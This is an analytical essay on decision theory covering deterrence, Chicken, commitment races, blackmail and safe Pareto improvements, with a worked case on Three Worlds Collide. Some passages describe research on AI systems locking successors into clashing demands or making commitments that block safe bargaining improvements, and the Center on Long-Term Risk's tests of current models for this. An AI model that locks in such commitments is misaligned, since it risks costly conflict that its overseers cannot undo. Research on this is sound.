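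Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose more if carried out than the whole policy gained. If retaliators are betrayed only 1% of the time, the policy calculation favours making a threat even when carrying it out would mean a loss of up to 267. By Gauthier's test, if one of A's ten rivals betrayed it, A should carry out the threat only if it would lose less than 24 by doing so. A threat with a loss of 100 would be favourable in expectation beforehand, but a rational A couldn't sincerely make it. If A meets only one rival in its whole history and that rival betrays it, A has no successes to offset the failure, so Gauthier's compromise gives it no reason to retaliate.

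### Errors and false accusations

So far A has known for certain that B betrayed it and that striking back would achieve nothing. Lewis thinks a commander in a nuclear war could hardly ever know the second. The commander would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more weapons ready to fire, or whether a counterattack might end the war. A counterattack might be useless, or it might be the only way to save the country. Lewis concludes that nuclear deterrence isn't paradoxical, because the intention to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seems right is frightening enough to deter.

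The same could be true of A. If A expected to lose 30 in a second attack and thought striking back had a 10% chance of preventing it, retaliation would save A 3 on average, more than the 2 it would lose by retaliating. A causal A would retaliate, and B would have a reason to fear retaliation. Lewis's solution works best when the weapons are so destructive that even a limited and purposeful counterattack would be terrible. It gives A much less protection if everyone can see that B's betrayal is complete and nothing remains to defend.

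A may also be wrong about the betrayal. A faulty sensor could register an attack that never happened, or a third civilisation could forge the evidence to get A to destroy B. If such false alarms are rare, A loses little directly. With *a* at 0.1 and a 5% chance of striking a B that had cooperated, A's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.59. But if B is also a retaliator, it will see an unprovoked attack and strike back.

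False alarms weaken deterrence too, because B gains less by cooperating. If A punishes 90% of betrayals, betrayal is worth 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3 to B. If A also strikes 5% of the time when B has cooperated, cooperation is worth 2.85 and B cooperates. If A strikes 60% of the time when B has cooperated, cooperation is worth only 1.2 and B does better by betraying A. Deterrence depends on the gap between how often A punishes betrayal and how often it punishes cooperation, which must be more than a third with these payoffs. Demanding better evidence before striking helps A only if it reduces mistaken strikes by more than it reduces deserved ones.

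B can also make mistakes. A junior commander might attack without orders, or a machine might fail. No threat can deter a pure accident, so accidents raise *a* and *b* together and make retaliation a worse policy. A could promise to forgive accidents, but then B would have a motive to disguise a deliberate betrayal as one. Punishing accidents at least gives B a reason to keep better control of its weapons.

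### Harm to innocents

Lewis thought an American counterattack would mainly harm the Soviet government's subjects, who obeyed it out of fear and were themselves its victims. He had some sympathy with vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from loyalty to one's own people, but he couldn't excuse vengeance that fell mainly on innocent people.

Harm of this kind may not even deter betrayal. B's rulers decide whether to betray A, and they may care little about what happens to everyone else. If they feel only a quarter of the harm that retaliation does to B, they lose 0.75, less than the 1 they gain from betrayal. A would then hurt B's people without having given B's rulers enough reason to cooperate. Threatening the rulers' own position would be more effective and harm fewer bystanders.

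A can include harm to innocents in its calculation by raising *k*. If it counts that harm as a further cost of 10, *k* becomes 12, and the policy of retaliating has the lower expected cost only if *a* is below 0.18, instead of 0.54. With *a* at 0.1, the policy still has the lower expected cost, 1.5 against 2.7. A policy theorist who accepts these figures has to say that A should harm the innocent after the threat has failed, because the threat was so unlikely to fail. Kavka would allow A to form the intention to retaliate but deny that A should act on it. His reasons against retaliating are moral and conclusive, so they don't become weaker as the probability of betrayal falls.

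### A rival that cannot predict

If B can't tell retaliators from other civilisations, *a* and *b* are equal, and retaliating only adds to A's losses. With both at 0.9, a retaliator loses 4.5 on average and a civilisation that doesn't retaliate loses 2.7. Retaliation is then irrational under all three families of theory. A vengeful causal reasoner of the kind Schwarz describes would retaliate anyway, since it enjoys revenge whether or not anyone foresaw it.

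A policy-based A could try to retaliate only against rivals that can predict it. It would need evidence other than the betrayal that B has this ability, such as a record of accurate forecasts or signs that B had copied A's archives. But if A spares every rival that seems unable to predict it, B can escape punishment by hiding its forecasts or choosing not to make any.

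## Who gives way when each side can predict the other?

A civilisation that predicts well, and acts sensibly on its predictions, is much easier to coerce with threats than one that makes no forecasts. The usual example is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose A and B both want the same empty star system. Each can either yield, meaning it is willing to share the system, or hold firm. A's payoff is listed first.

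| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A holds firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither option dominates, because A should hold firm if B yields and yield if B holds firm. If neither side can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each holds firm half the time and gets 2.5 on average.

Now suppose B predicts A perfectly and plays its best response, and A knows this. If A yields, B holds firm and A gets 2. If A holds firm, B yields, because 2 is better than 1. So A holds firm and gets 4, while B gets 2, less than the 2.5 it could expect if neither side could predict the other. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, and finds that Chicken and five other two-by-two games are vulnerable to it.

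Holding firm can be better for A even if B's forecasts are imperfect. If B's forecasts are right with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from holding firm and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* from yielding. Holding firm is better whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.9, A can expect 3.7 from holding firm and 2.1 from yielding.

An evidential reasoner uses those figures, and so does a functional reasoner if B has modelled its reasoning. A causal A holds firm only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to have yielded. If A expects to hold firm, it infers that B has probably yielded, which makes holding firm better. If A expects to yield, it infers that B is probably holding firm, which makes yielding better. Either expectation confirms itself, so a causal A could end up with 2 merely because it initially expected to yield.

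B suffers from its foresight only if A knows about it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a predictor that reciprocates wants others to know how accurate it is, but in Chicken, a predictor that best-responds should hide its ability. Brams tries to escape the paradox by letting both players make moves and countermoves after their initial choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games.

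In other games, foresight helps both sides. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, find eight two-by-two games in which a good enough predictor can bring about an outcome that each player ranks first or second, even though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. They think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one of these games, with the United States as the predictor.

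| | US blockades Cuba | US bombs the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Soviets withdraw the missiles | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Soviets keep the missiles | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

If the United States predicts perfectly, the Soviet Union gets 3 by withdrawing and 1 by keeping the missiles, so it withdraws and both sides get 3. Many analysts have instead modelled the crisis as Chicken, in which the United States, unlike in this game, would rather give way to a firm opponent than fight.

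Brams and Kilgour quote Robert Kennedy as evidence that the Americans did prefer to fight: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." A government playing Chicken would have every reason to say the same, so the remark is weak evidence about which game the Americans were playing.

### The demand game

Foresight can lead to even larger losses when there is more to divide. In the demand game, two players share 10 units. Each claims a whole number of units, and if the claims add up to 10 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise neither gets anything.

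Suppose A always claims 9. If B is a perfect predictor, it foresees this and claims 1, because 1 is better than nothing. The strategy requires no intelligence from A. If B claims 5 unless it predicts that A will claim 9, and its predictions have accuracy *p*, A expects 9*p* from claiming 9 and 5 from claiming 5. Claiming 9 is therefore better for A when *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

B could protect itself by claiming 5 whatever it predicts A will do. An A that can predict B would then claim 5 as well. But if A is going to adapt to B, B would do even better by claiming 9. A has the same incentive, so each side wants the other to be the one that adapts.

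### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents as both bullies and cowards if they care only about the expected consequences of their acts. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit as early as it can.

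For Kokotajlo, which side binds itself "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it does so, not on the date. Suppose B studies A, foresees that A will one day bind itself without looking at B, and gives way in advance. A has then won the race, even if it binds itself a thousand years after B's decision.

Suppose A is deciding whether to bind itself to hold firm before it looks at B. Let *s* be the probability that B has already done the same without looking at A. An unbound B will see A's commitment and yield, so binding itself is worth 4(1 − *s*) + *s* = 4 − 3*s*. If A looks first, it gets 2 from a bound B, and we assume it shares with an unbound B and gets 3, so looking is worth 3 − *s*. If A puts *s* at 0.2, it expects 3.4 from binding itself and 2.8 from looking, so it binds itself. If B makes the same estimate about A, both bind themselves and get 1 each.

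Commitments can conflict even when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

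Suppose there are 10 units to divide, and A can use all of them but B can use only 5. The Nash solution gives 5 to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 6.7 for A and 3.3 for B. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 6.7, and B has committed to fight unless it gets 5, they will go to war even though neither set out to exploit the other.

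Both sides would gain by learning more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early. They may therefore commit before considering that their ideas of fairness might differ. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks they deserve much more thought because the stakes are high.

An obvious defence is to commit before modelling the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, relied on this defence until its author found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The post now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, its proposal may prevent a disaster. The defence couldn't have prevented the war over 10 units, because neither side looked at the other before committing.

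### What policy-based theories leave open

In Chicken, if B has modelled A's reasoning and best-responds to it, an A that follows functional decision theory can hold firm without visibly committing first, for example by throwing out its steering wheel. But this works only when one side adapts to the other.

Suppose A chooses its policy before observing anything about B. It thinks 80% of rivals yield to a firm opponent and 20% hold firm whatever happens. Holding firm against everyone is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Yielding only to rivals that A foresees holding firm would be worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 if the other 80% still yielded. But if those rivals can read A's policy, they will hold firm too, because they can see that A will then yield. A would get 2 from every rival, so holding firm against everyone is the better policy.

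B can make the same calculation about A. If each counts the other among the 80% that adapt, both hold firm and get 1 each. The instruction to choose the best policy doesn't determine which of them should adapt.

It also isn't clear which beliefs count as the ones an updateless A had before it observed anything. A could learn that B is stubborn by watching B, or work this out in advance from a general theory of how civilisations reason. A's best policy is to yield if its starting beliefs include that conclusion, but it may be to hold firm if A fixes its policy before reaching it.

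No real civilisation can work out everything its beliefs imply, so A has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. The incentive to commit first therefore becomes an incentive to stop thinking early, and supporters of updateless theories have no agreed rule for when to stop.

### Refusing blackmail

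Blackmail has much the same structure. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* gives these payoffs, with the victim's first:

| | No blackmail | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Victim would pay | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Victim would refuse | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |

Once the blackmailer makes a demand, the victim loses 2 by paying and 10 by refusing. But a blackmailer who foresees a refusal makes no demand, so the victim loses nothing. Foresight therefore hurts the blackmailer, as it hurt B in Chicken. If instead the victim foresees that the blackmailer will go ahead whatever happens, the victim does best to pay.

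In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish information ruinous to both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the victim perfectly, and she starts the program and has a blackmail letter sent only if she expects to be paid. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory pay when the letter arrives, but an agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse, so it never gets a letter.

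The argument for refusing is very sensitive to her accuracy. Suppose she makes her demand if and only if she predicts payment, and is right with probability *p*. A payer loses the price with probability *p*, and a refuser suffers the harm with probability 1 − *p*. Refusing is the better policy when

*p* > harm / (harm + price).

| Case | Price | Harm | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoffs above | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |
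| Yudkowsky and Soares | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Schwarz's $1 demand, counting ruin as $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Refusing the $1 demand in Schwarz's example looks absurd, but even a policy-based reasoner should pay it unless the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than about once in a million cases. (If paying one blackmailer would lead others to ask for more, the true price is higher than $1.) Part of the absurdity therefore comes from the small size of the demand rather than from following a policy.

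Schwarz, who would pay however accurate the blackmailer is, also finds it odd that functional decision theory values refusal for making blackmail less likely, since the benefit then comes from situations in which there is no blackmail to refuse. A policy theorist can accept this description because it fits any successful deterrent.

A civilisation can also refuse only some of the time. Suppose B in the demand game accepts 1 unit from a stubborn claimant half the time, and otherwise insists on 5. A then gets 4.5 on average if it claims 9, but 5 if it claims 5. So A has no reason to be stubborn if it knows B's policy, and B still gets 1 unit from half of the claimants that are stubborn anyway. But the policy can't influence A if A locked in its claim before finding out how B would respond.

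Refusal can also discourage other extortionists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests this may explain why many people have a strong intuition against giving in. Successful bargaining doesn't encourage extortionists as giving in can, because it gives nobody a reason to harm you. But when A and B meet alone and only once, refusal is useful only if the extortionist foresaw it.

### Telling punishment from extortion

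A policy of refusing all threats would make A impossible to blackmail, but if B had the same policy, A couldn't deter B from betrayal. Supporters of functional and updateless decision theories therefore want a way to distinguish threats an agent should ignore from consequences it should take into account. One proposed criterion is that a threat is something its maker wouldn't do if it knew the target would ignore it.

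The criterion works well in simple cases. The blackmailer with the computer program is making a threat, because she wouldn't start the program if she knew you would ignore her. A bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage isn't making a threat. It wants its money back and would repossess the house even if you were certain to ignore its letters, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

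But A's policy of retaliating against betrayal also counts as a threat, because A would be better off without it if B were certain to ignore it. By this criterion, B should ignore the policy and betray A. In Chicken, each side would yield if it knew that the other would hold firm regardless. Each side's firmness is therefore a threat that the other should ignore, so both hold firm and get 1 each.

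An extortionist could also get round the criterion by changing its values. If it came to enjoy destroying cities that refused to pay, it would destroy them whether or not its victims ignored it. We could reply that it would never have acquired those values if it had known that we would ignore the resulting threats. The criterion then depends on how far back we look. Updateless theories have the same difficulty with the standpoint before any observation. The reply would also cover the vengeful streak that Schwarz suggests giving to agents.

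Separating punishment from extortion requires a baseline, which is what each side would get if neither exploited nor threatened the other. If the baseline is mutual defection, A and B each get 1. When B betrays A, B gets 4, and A's retaliation brings B back down to 1. B has lost only what it gained by the betrayal, so this looks like punishment. It would be extortion if A threatened to reduce a peaceful B to −10 unless B handed over a planet.

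This baseline is plausible for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but A and B may not agree on one for the empty star system. If A discovered it and B sent the first settlers, each can regard itself as the owner and the other's firmness as extortion. The two sides that went to war over 10 units also disagreed about what each was entitled to. Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards can't use a baseline of this kind, because they ignore whether past misconduct created the current options.

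### Commitments that depend on the other side's

A commitment can be conditional. A could bind itself to yield in Chicken if B has bound itself to the same rule, and to hold firm otherwise. If B reads this before committing itself, it gets 3 by adopting the rule, 2 by yielding and 1 by holding firm. So B adopts the rule, and they share the star system.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds that have $10,000 each. Both value every dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000. But if only one gives to climate charities, it gets 20,000 and the fund that cleans its streets gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the funds can solve it if each makes its climate donation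 conditional on the other's.

Civilisations that can't exchange such commitments all at once might disarm in stages, with each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the steps must be scheduled so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does can be computationally hard.

Conditional commitments help only if each side can read the other's in time, as they can in the program games. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.) If commitments take time to verify, both systems may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. A waiting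 period during which both could withdraw would let both systems see the clash, but each would want the other to withdraw, so they would be playing Chicken again.

### Making conflict cheaper

Even if some demands are going to clash, the two sides can try to reduce the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. They don't have to agree on a fair division first.

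One version replaces a war with a simulation of it. Suppose A and B each demand 6 of the 10 units. If they fought, the war would destroy 6 units and leave A with 3 and B with 1. They could instead agree to make the same demands as before but simulate the war if talks fail. They would then divide all 10 units in the same 3-to-1 ratio, so A would get 7.5 and B 2.5. If their demands turn out to be compatible, the agreement changes nothing. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

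Another version uses a surrogate goal. Suppose A designs its next government to care slightly more about a worthless monument than about its cities. An extortionist can then get the same concessions by threatening the monument. If A refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, A loses a monument instead of a city. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

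Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that if A only pretends to value the monument, the extortionist might see through this and threaten A's original goal after all. The same thing happens if A really does value the monument but the extortionist doesn't believe it, though A is then no worse off than before. A rival that can simulate A is less likely to believe a pretence or doubt a real change, so for once its predictive ability helps both sides.

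"Safe" describes the outcome when everyone takes part, and doesn't guarantee that everyone will want to. If war would do little harm, A may demand more. B will therefore want assurance that A's demands don't depend on the agreement, and DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might provide it. Under "participation independence", A demands the same share whether or not B takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" also requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part. If A demands 60% in either case, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, it meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether B should insist on both.

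DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which each side would choose to take part. Their arrangement leaves each side at least as well off as if it had given in completely to the other's demands, so when A and B both demand 6, each gets at least 4. But they assumed that the two sides commit independently, and that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, which would be very difficult for two civilisations that had just met. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. They found efficient methods for deciding in some cases whether such an improvement exists, and proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

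DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty earlier commitments could rule them out. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether current AI models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely block these improvements. It also reports that a shortage of researchers is holding the work back.

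A and B may also want different improvements. After the simulated war, A would like to divide the 10 units in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives it 7.5. B could propose that each side keep what the war would have left it and take half of the 6 units they saved, which gives A 6 and B 4. Both proposals are better for both sides than fighting. But if each side has bound itself to accept only its own proposal, they will fight the real war and get 3 and 1.

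## A worked case: the three species in Three Worlds Collide

In Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide*, a powerful species makes humanity what it considers a fair offer, and some humans would rather destroy an inhabited star system than accept. Yudkowsky says he wrote the story to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct. The story has no payoff table, and readers disagreed about which moves count as cooperation.

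### The offer

Ships in the story travel through "starlines", wormholes that link pairs of stars and vanish if the star at one end explodes. A human ship from the colony of Huygens takes one to the site of a nova. There its crew meets the Babyeaters, a crystalline species that eats most of its own children after they have learned to talk.

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, the Babyeaters leave their ship undefended. Akon, the human commander, takes this as goodwill and leaves his own ship undefended in return. He assumes that no species could colonise space without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma. His pilot objects that the Babyeaters give up nothing by the gesture, because the humans could break any shield they put up. Better evidence of goodwill is that the Babyeaters could have fired before anyone noticed them, and didn't. Like Akon, the Babyeaters expect well-behaved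 strangers to think as they do, and they seem to conclude from the humans' restraint that humans eat babies too.

A third species, the Superhappies, has much better technology and abhors suffering. Its envoy proposes that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children become conscious. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also start eating infants of their own that were not yet conscious. The crew doubts that it can refuse.

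Meanwhile, the ship's engineer has discovered from the Babyeaters' scientific data that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode. When the envoy returns for an answer, Akon warns her that other humans may decide differently. She asks whether he is an exceptional human decision-maker, and he says not particularly. She replies that his decision is then "strongly indicative" of what other humans will decide. He tells her that he is inclined to accept. After he also tells her that humans and Babyeaters aren't allies, her ship destroys the Babyeaters' ship. Talks with them had "failed, as predicted". Before leaving, she says that her people will deal with the Babyeaters first, which may take several weeks. The humans go home.

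The crew's main options differ in whom the Superhappies can still reach.

| Option | Can the Superhappies reach humanity? | Can they reach the Babyeaters? | Immediate human deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the compromise | Yes | Yes | None |
| Destroy the star at the meeting place | No | No | The crew |
| Return home and destroy Huygens's star | No | Yes | The crew and about 15 billion others |

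Akon rejects the second option because the Babyeaters' children would keep dying. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, the Confessor, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity, stuns Akon, takes the ship home and destroys Huygens's star.

### Had the Superhappies foreseen a betrayal?

Before Yudkowsky published the endings, one reader argued that the crew faced a Newcomb-like problem. If the envoy was telling the truth, and humans are no harder to model than Babyeaters, then the Superhappies had already foreseen whatever the crew would do and taken it into account.

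The Babyeaters' refusal is weak evidence of such foresight. Several readers thought the offer was so one-sided that anyone could have predicted the refusal. An open refusal is also easier to predict than a secret betrayal that the betrayer hasn't yet thought of.

The envoy's inference from Akon to other humans is weaker still. Any suitable ship can destroy a star, so she needed to know whether *every* human in a position to do so would hold back. Suppose Akon's answer made her 99% sure of each of 100 captains. If they decide independently, the chance that all keep the bargain is only about 37%. Another reader asked why everyone was treating a whole species as a single decision-maker. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of the chapter, adds that humans who heard of the offer would probably turn to someone with a better answer than Akon's; if so, an unexceptional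 commander is a poor guide to what humanity will do.

Yudkowsky replied that the Superhappies are bad at modelling minds unlike their own, however fast they think. They share thoughts through sex, which they can't yet do with humans, and they can't simulate a human brain from scratch. They withhold information but have little experience with deception. They also don't share humans' attachment to their present selves, so they believe they are offering a good trade. The envoy's parting hope that the humans won't mind waiting shows how little she understands them.

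Akon also meant what he said, which Yudkowsky points out would defeat many kinds of lie detector. In a sense the envoy predicted Akon correctly, because he would have kept his word if the Confessor hadn't stunned him to prevent it. The equivalent in a program game would be reading one program's source code and then playing against a different program.

### Who defected first?

Some readers thought the humans owed the Superhappies nothing. The Babyeaters had held their fire and the Superhappies had destroyed the Babyeaters' ship, so these readers thought humanity should cooperate with the Babyeaters and defect against the Superhappies. Yudkowsky answered that the Superhappies saw a compromise between everyone's values as cooperation and the Babyeaters' refusal to compromise as defection.

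Each side judges defection against a different baseline. The Superhappies defected as soon as they fired if the baseline is that everyone leaves everyone else alone, but the Babyeaters defected first if it is an even-handed merger of values. One reader challenged the merger on its own terms, arguing that fair-minded Babyeaters in the stronger position would never have proposed it. Yudkowsky's reply explains why the Superhappies feel no guilt, but it doesn't show that the humans should accept the Superhappies' baseline.

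For predicting the Superhappies, it matters more whether they treat those who accept differently from those who refuse. They destroyed the Babyeaters' ship, whose crew refused, and released the human ship, whose commander accepted, as a reciprocating predictor would. But destroying the Babyeaters' ship also made the coming invasion easier, and Yudkowsky gives strategic reasons for releasing the humans. The Superhappies weren't sure whether Huygens would blow itself up if an apparently cooperative ship failed to return, and had no forces close enough to secure the system in time.

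On that account, the Superhappies could have released the ship without trusting its crew. Suppose they wanted only to keep the route open. They would release the ship if they thought the crew was less likely to destroy Huygens's star than the colonists would be if the ship disappeared. They would accept a 30% risk from the crew if the risk from the colonists was 40%. The ship's release is therefore poor evidence that the Superhappies predicted the crew would act in good faith.

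### Is it a Prisoner's Dilemma at all?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One reader pointed out that humans who destroy Huygens seem to have the opposite preference, because they would rather lose the colony and all contact with the Superhappies than accept the compromise. They also don't get the higher payoff of defecting alone, since, as another reader noted, they would miss out on the new art and humour and the Superhappies' technology.

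A third reader rejected these labels. Relying on timeless decision theory, the reader argued that the humans should make whichever decision is best after accounting for how their decision procedure affects the outcome, and that "cooperation" is just a name for that decision. On this view, letting a sincere Akon mislead the Superhappies and then destroying Huygens's star was the closest analogue to cooperating in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

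This is a reasonable use of the theory, but it is odd to call the act cooperation when the Superhappies would hardly recognise it as that. It also leaves open whether destroying Huygens's star is the best policy.

### The causal verdict

Once the Superhappies have released the ship, the crew faces roughly choice (b), where the other side has already moved. A causal reasoner ignores any forecast that led to the release and compares what each act would cause.

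Let *M* be how bad it would be for humanity to undergo the change, after allowing for the Superhappies' gifts, and *F* how bad it would be to lose the people of Huygens. Let *z* be the probability that the route stays closed. If the Superhappies find another way in, humanity loses Huygens and undergoes the change anyway. They might also retaliate, at a further cost to humanity of *H*. Destroying the star is better when

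*zM* > *F* + (1 − *z*)*H*.

Yudkowsky puts *z* close to 1. He thinks humans would be exceedingly unlikely to meet either species again, because the starline network bears no relation to ordinary distance. One reader expected the Superhappies to find another route surprisingly soon, because they expand so fast. Their ship grows at 2% an hour and could split in two every 35 hours. If *z* is only one half, and the Superhappies would not retaliate, *M* has to be more than twice *F*.

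The story doesn't give the size of the human population, which makes *F* hard to compare with *M*. One reader suggested it might be 15 trillion, which would put one person in a thousand at Huygens. Readers also expected some people to kill themselves rather than be changed. If more than one in a thousand did, more people would die from the compromise than from the explosion. But many readers didn't find the offer bad, and one would have accepted it to get better technology before a less friendly species arrived. For them *M* is small or negative, so they should leave the star alone.

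The crew's haste needs a separate justification. Huygens's president says that eight hours would be enough to evacuate the planet with ships from Earth, but the star explodes after 3 hours and 41 minutes. Waiting is better if the chance that the Superhappies arrive during the extra hours is less than *F*/*M*. The crew should accept a risk of up to 10% if *M* is ten times *F*, but only 0.1% if *M* is a thousand times *F*. The envoy had spoken of several weeks. So the crew should act at once only if *M* is enormous or they suspect that the Superhappies have seen through their deception and are close behind. A causal reasoner can't ignore the Superhappies' forecast altogether, since it affects what the Superhappies may be doing now.

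One reader's plan would have spared Huygens. The humans would wait about a week for the Superhappies' fleet to pass through to the Babyeaters, then destroy the star at the meeting place. This would protect humanity and still let the fleet reach the Babyeaters' children. In the formula, *F* would fall from 15 billion deaths to the deaths of one crew, or to zero if a robotic ship could destroy the star. The plan depends on whether anyone could watch the fleet pass without being noticed, which is unclear from the story.

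### The evidential verdict

An evidential reasoner uses the same formula if the crew has already seen everything the Superhappies did because of their forecast, because the crew's choice is no evidence about a release it has watched happen. The Superhappies also seem too unlike humans for Oesterheld's argument about similar opponents to have much force.

But one reader suggested that the Superhappies might have a way of stopping the explosion and might already have put it in place. Suppose they do this, unseen by the crew, if and only if they predict an attempt, and that their predictions are 90% accurate. Suppose also that a successful attempt is worth 10 more to the humans than the compromise, and a failed one 5 less. For an evidential reasoner, trying is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 relative to accepting the compromise, so it accepts.

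A causal reasoner tries if it thinks the chance of success is more than one-third. But if it is sure it will try, it should expect to fail, and if it is sure it won't, it should expect that an attempt would succeed. So it has the same trouble settling on a choice as the traveller deciding between Damascus and Aleppo.

The figures matter a great deal. The same reader thought the Superhappies wouldn't punish a failed attempt. If failure makes nothing worse and success would be an improvement, both reasoners should try.

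### The policy verdict

A policy-based reasoner would ask what kind of ship the humans should have been when the Superhappies decided whether to release it. Suppose the Superhappies release a ship only if they predict, with accuracy *p*, that its crew will keep the bargain. Otherwise they destroy the ship and change humanity anyway. Let *G* be what humanity gains, compared with the compromise, if a released crew closes the route, and *Q* what it loses, on top of the change, if the Superhappies destroy the ship. A policy of closing the route is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pQ*, and a policy of keeping the bargain is worth −(1 − *p*)*Q*. Closing the route is the better policy when

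(1 − *p*)*G* > (2*p* − 1)*Q*.

At *p* = 0.9, *G* has to be more than 8 times *Q*, and at *p* = 0.99 more than 98 times. Both conditions are easily met if *G* is the value of keeping humanity as it is and *Q* is the lives of one crew. The hitchhiker in the desert should be trustworthy because he would die if he were misread, but humanity gains little from being trustworthy here, since the Superhappies intend to change it either way.

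*Q* would be larger if the Superhappies withheld their gifts from people they distrusted, but they don't seem inclined to. In the ending where humanity is changed, they adopt some of the Babyeaters' values even though the Babyeaters rejected the bargain. When a reader asked why, Yudkowsky answered that the Superhappies were being nice. If their generosity doesn't depend on what others do, a policy-based reasoner doesn't need to earn it.

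The condition assumes that the forecast depends on the crew's reasoning. If the Superhappies knew only what Akon told them, as Yudkowsky's reply suggests, a functional reasoner in the Confessor's place would treat their forecast as fixed and compare consequences, much as a causal reasoner would. Functional decision theory then recommends closing the route whenever *G* is positive. If the lives at Huygens matter more than what humanity would lose by changing, *G* is negative and every theory recommends keeping the bargain.

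The Superhappies will remember the betrayal and may trust the next species like humanity less. Under timeless decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the choice of everyone who reasons as it does, so humanity has to count that species' losses too, if it cares about them. The story doesn't say whether such a species exists.

### Bargaining with the star

The reader who called the explosion the analogue of cooperation thought more rational players would have used the *power* to destroy the star as leverage, so that both sides could have done better than losing Huygens. But revealing such a weapon gives the Superhappies a reason to destroy the ship immediately, so the reader thought they should have had a protocol that prevented them from doing so, for their own benefit as well as humanity's.

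This would not be extortion by the criterion that a threat is something its maker wouldn't do if it knew the target would ignore it. The Confessor destroys the star without asking for anything, so a crew like his would be giving an honest warning. The Superhappies' plan to change humanity isn't a threat by this criterion either, because they mean to go ahead whatever humanity says. Other readers proposed booby-trapping inhabited systems and threatening to blow them up, counting on the Superhappies' distress at suffering. This looks like extortion, and the Superhappies could make it less effective by editing their own minds. They had already said that they might replace their sympathetic pain with a painless urge to help.

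*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* notes that agents with free access to their own source code can precommit easily. The Superhappies are close to being such agents because they can rewrite their own desires, while the humans would have to rely on machinery. One reader proposed fitting Huygens with tamper-proof backup self-destruct systems. Another joked that the Confessor should stun himself to help commit the ship.

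The slow explosion is a practical obstacle, because the Superhappies could arrive and attack before it finished. But if they stayed away for weeks, the humans could evacuate Huygens and prepare the star in advance. Closing the route would then kill few people, and the Superhappies would have good reason to believe the humans would do it.
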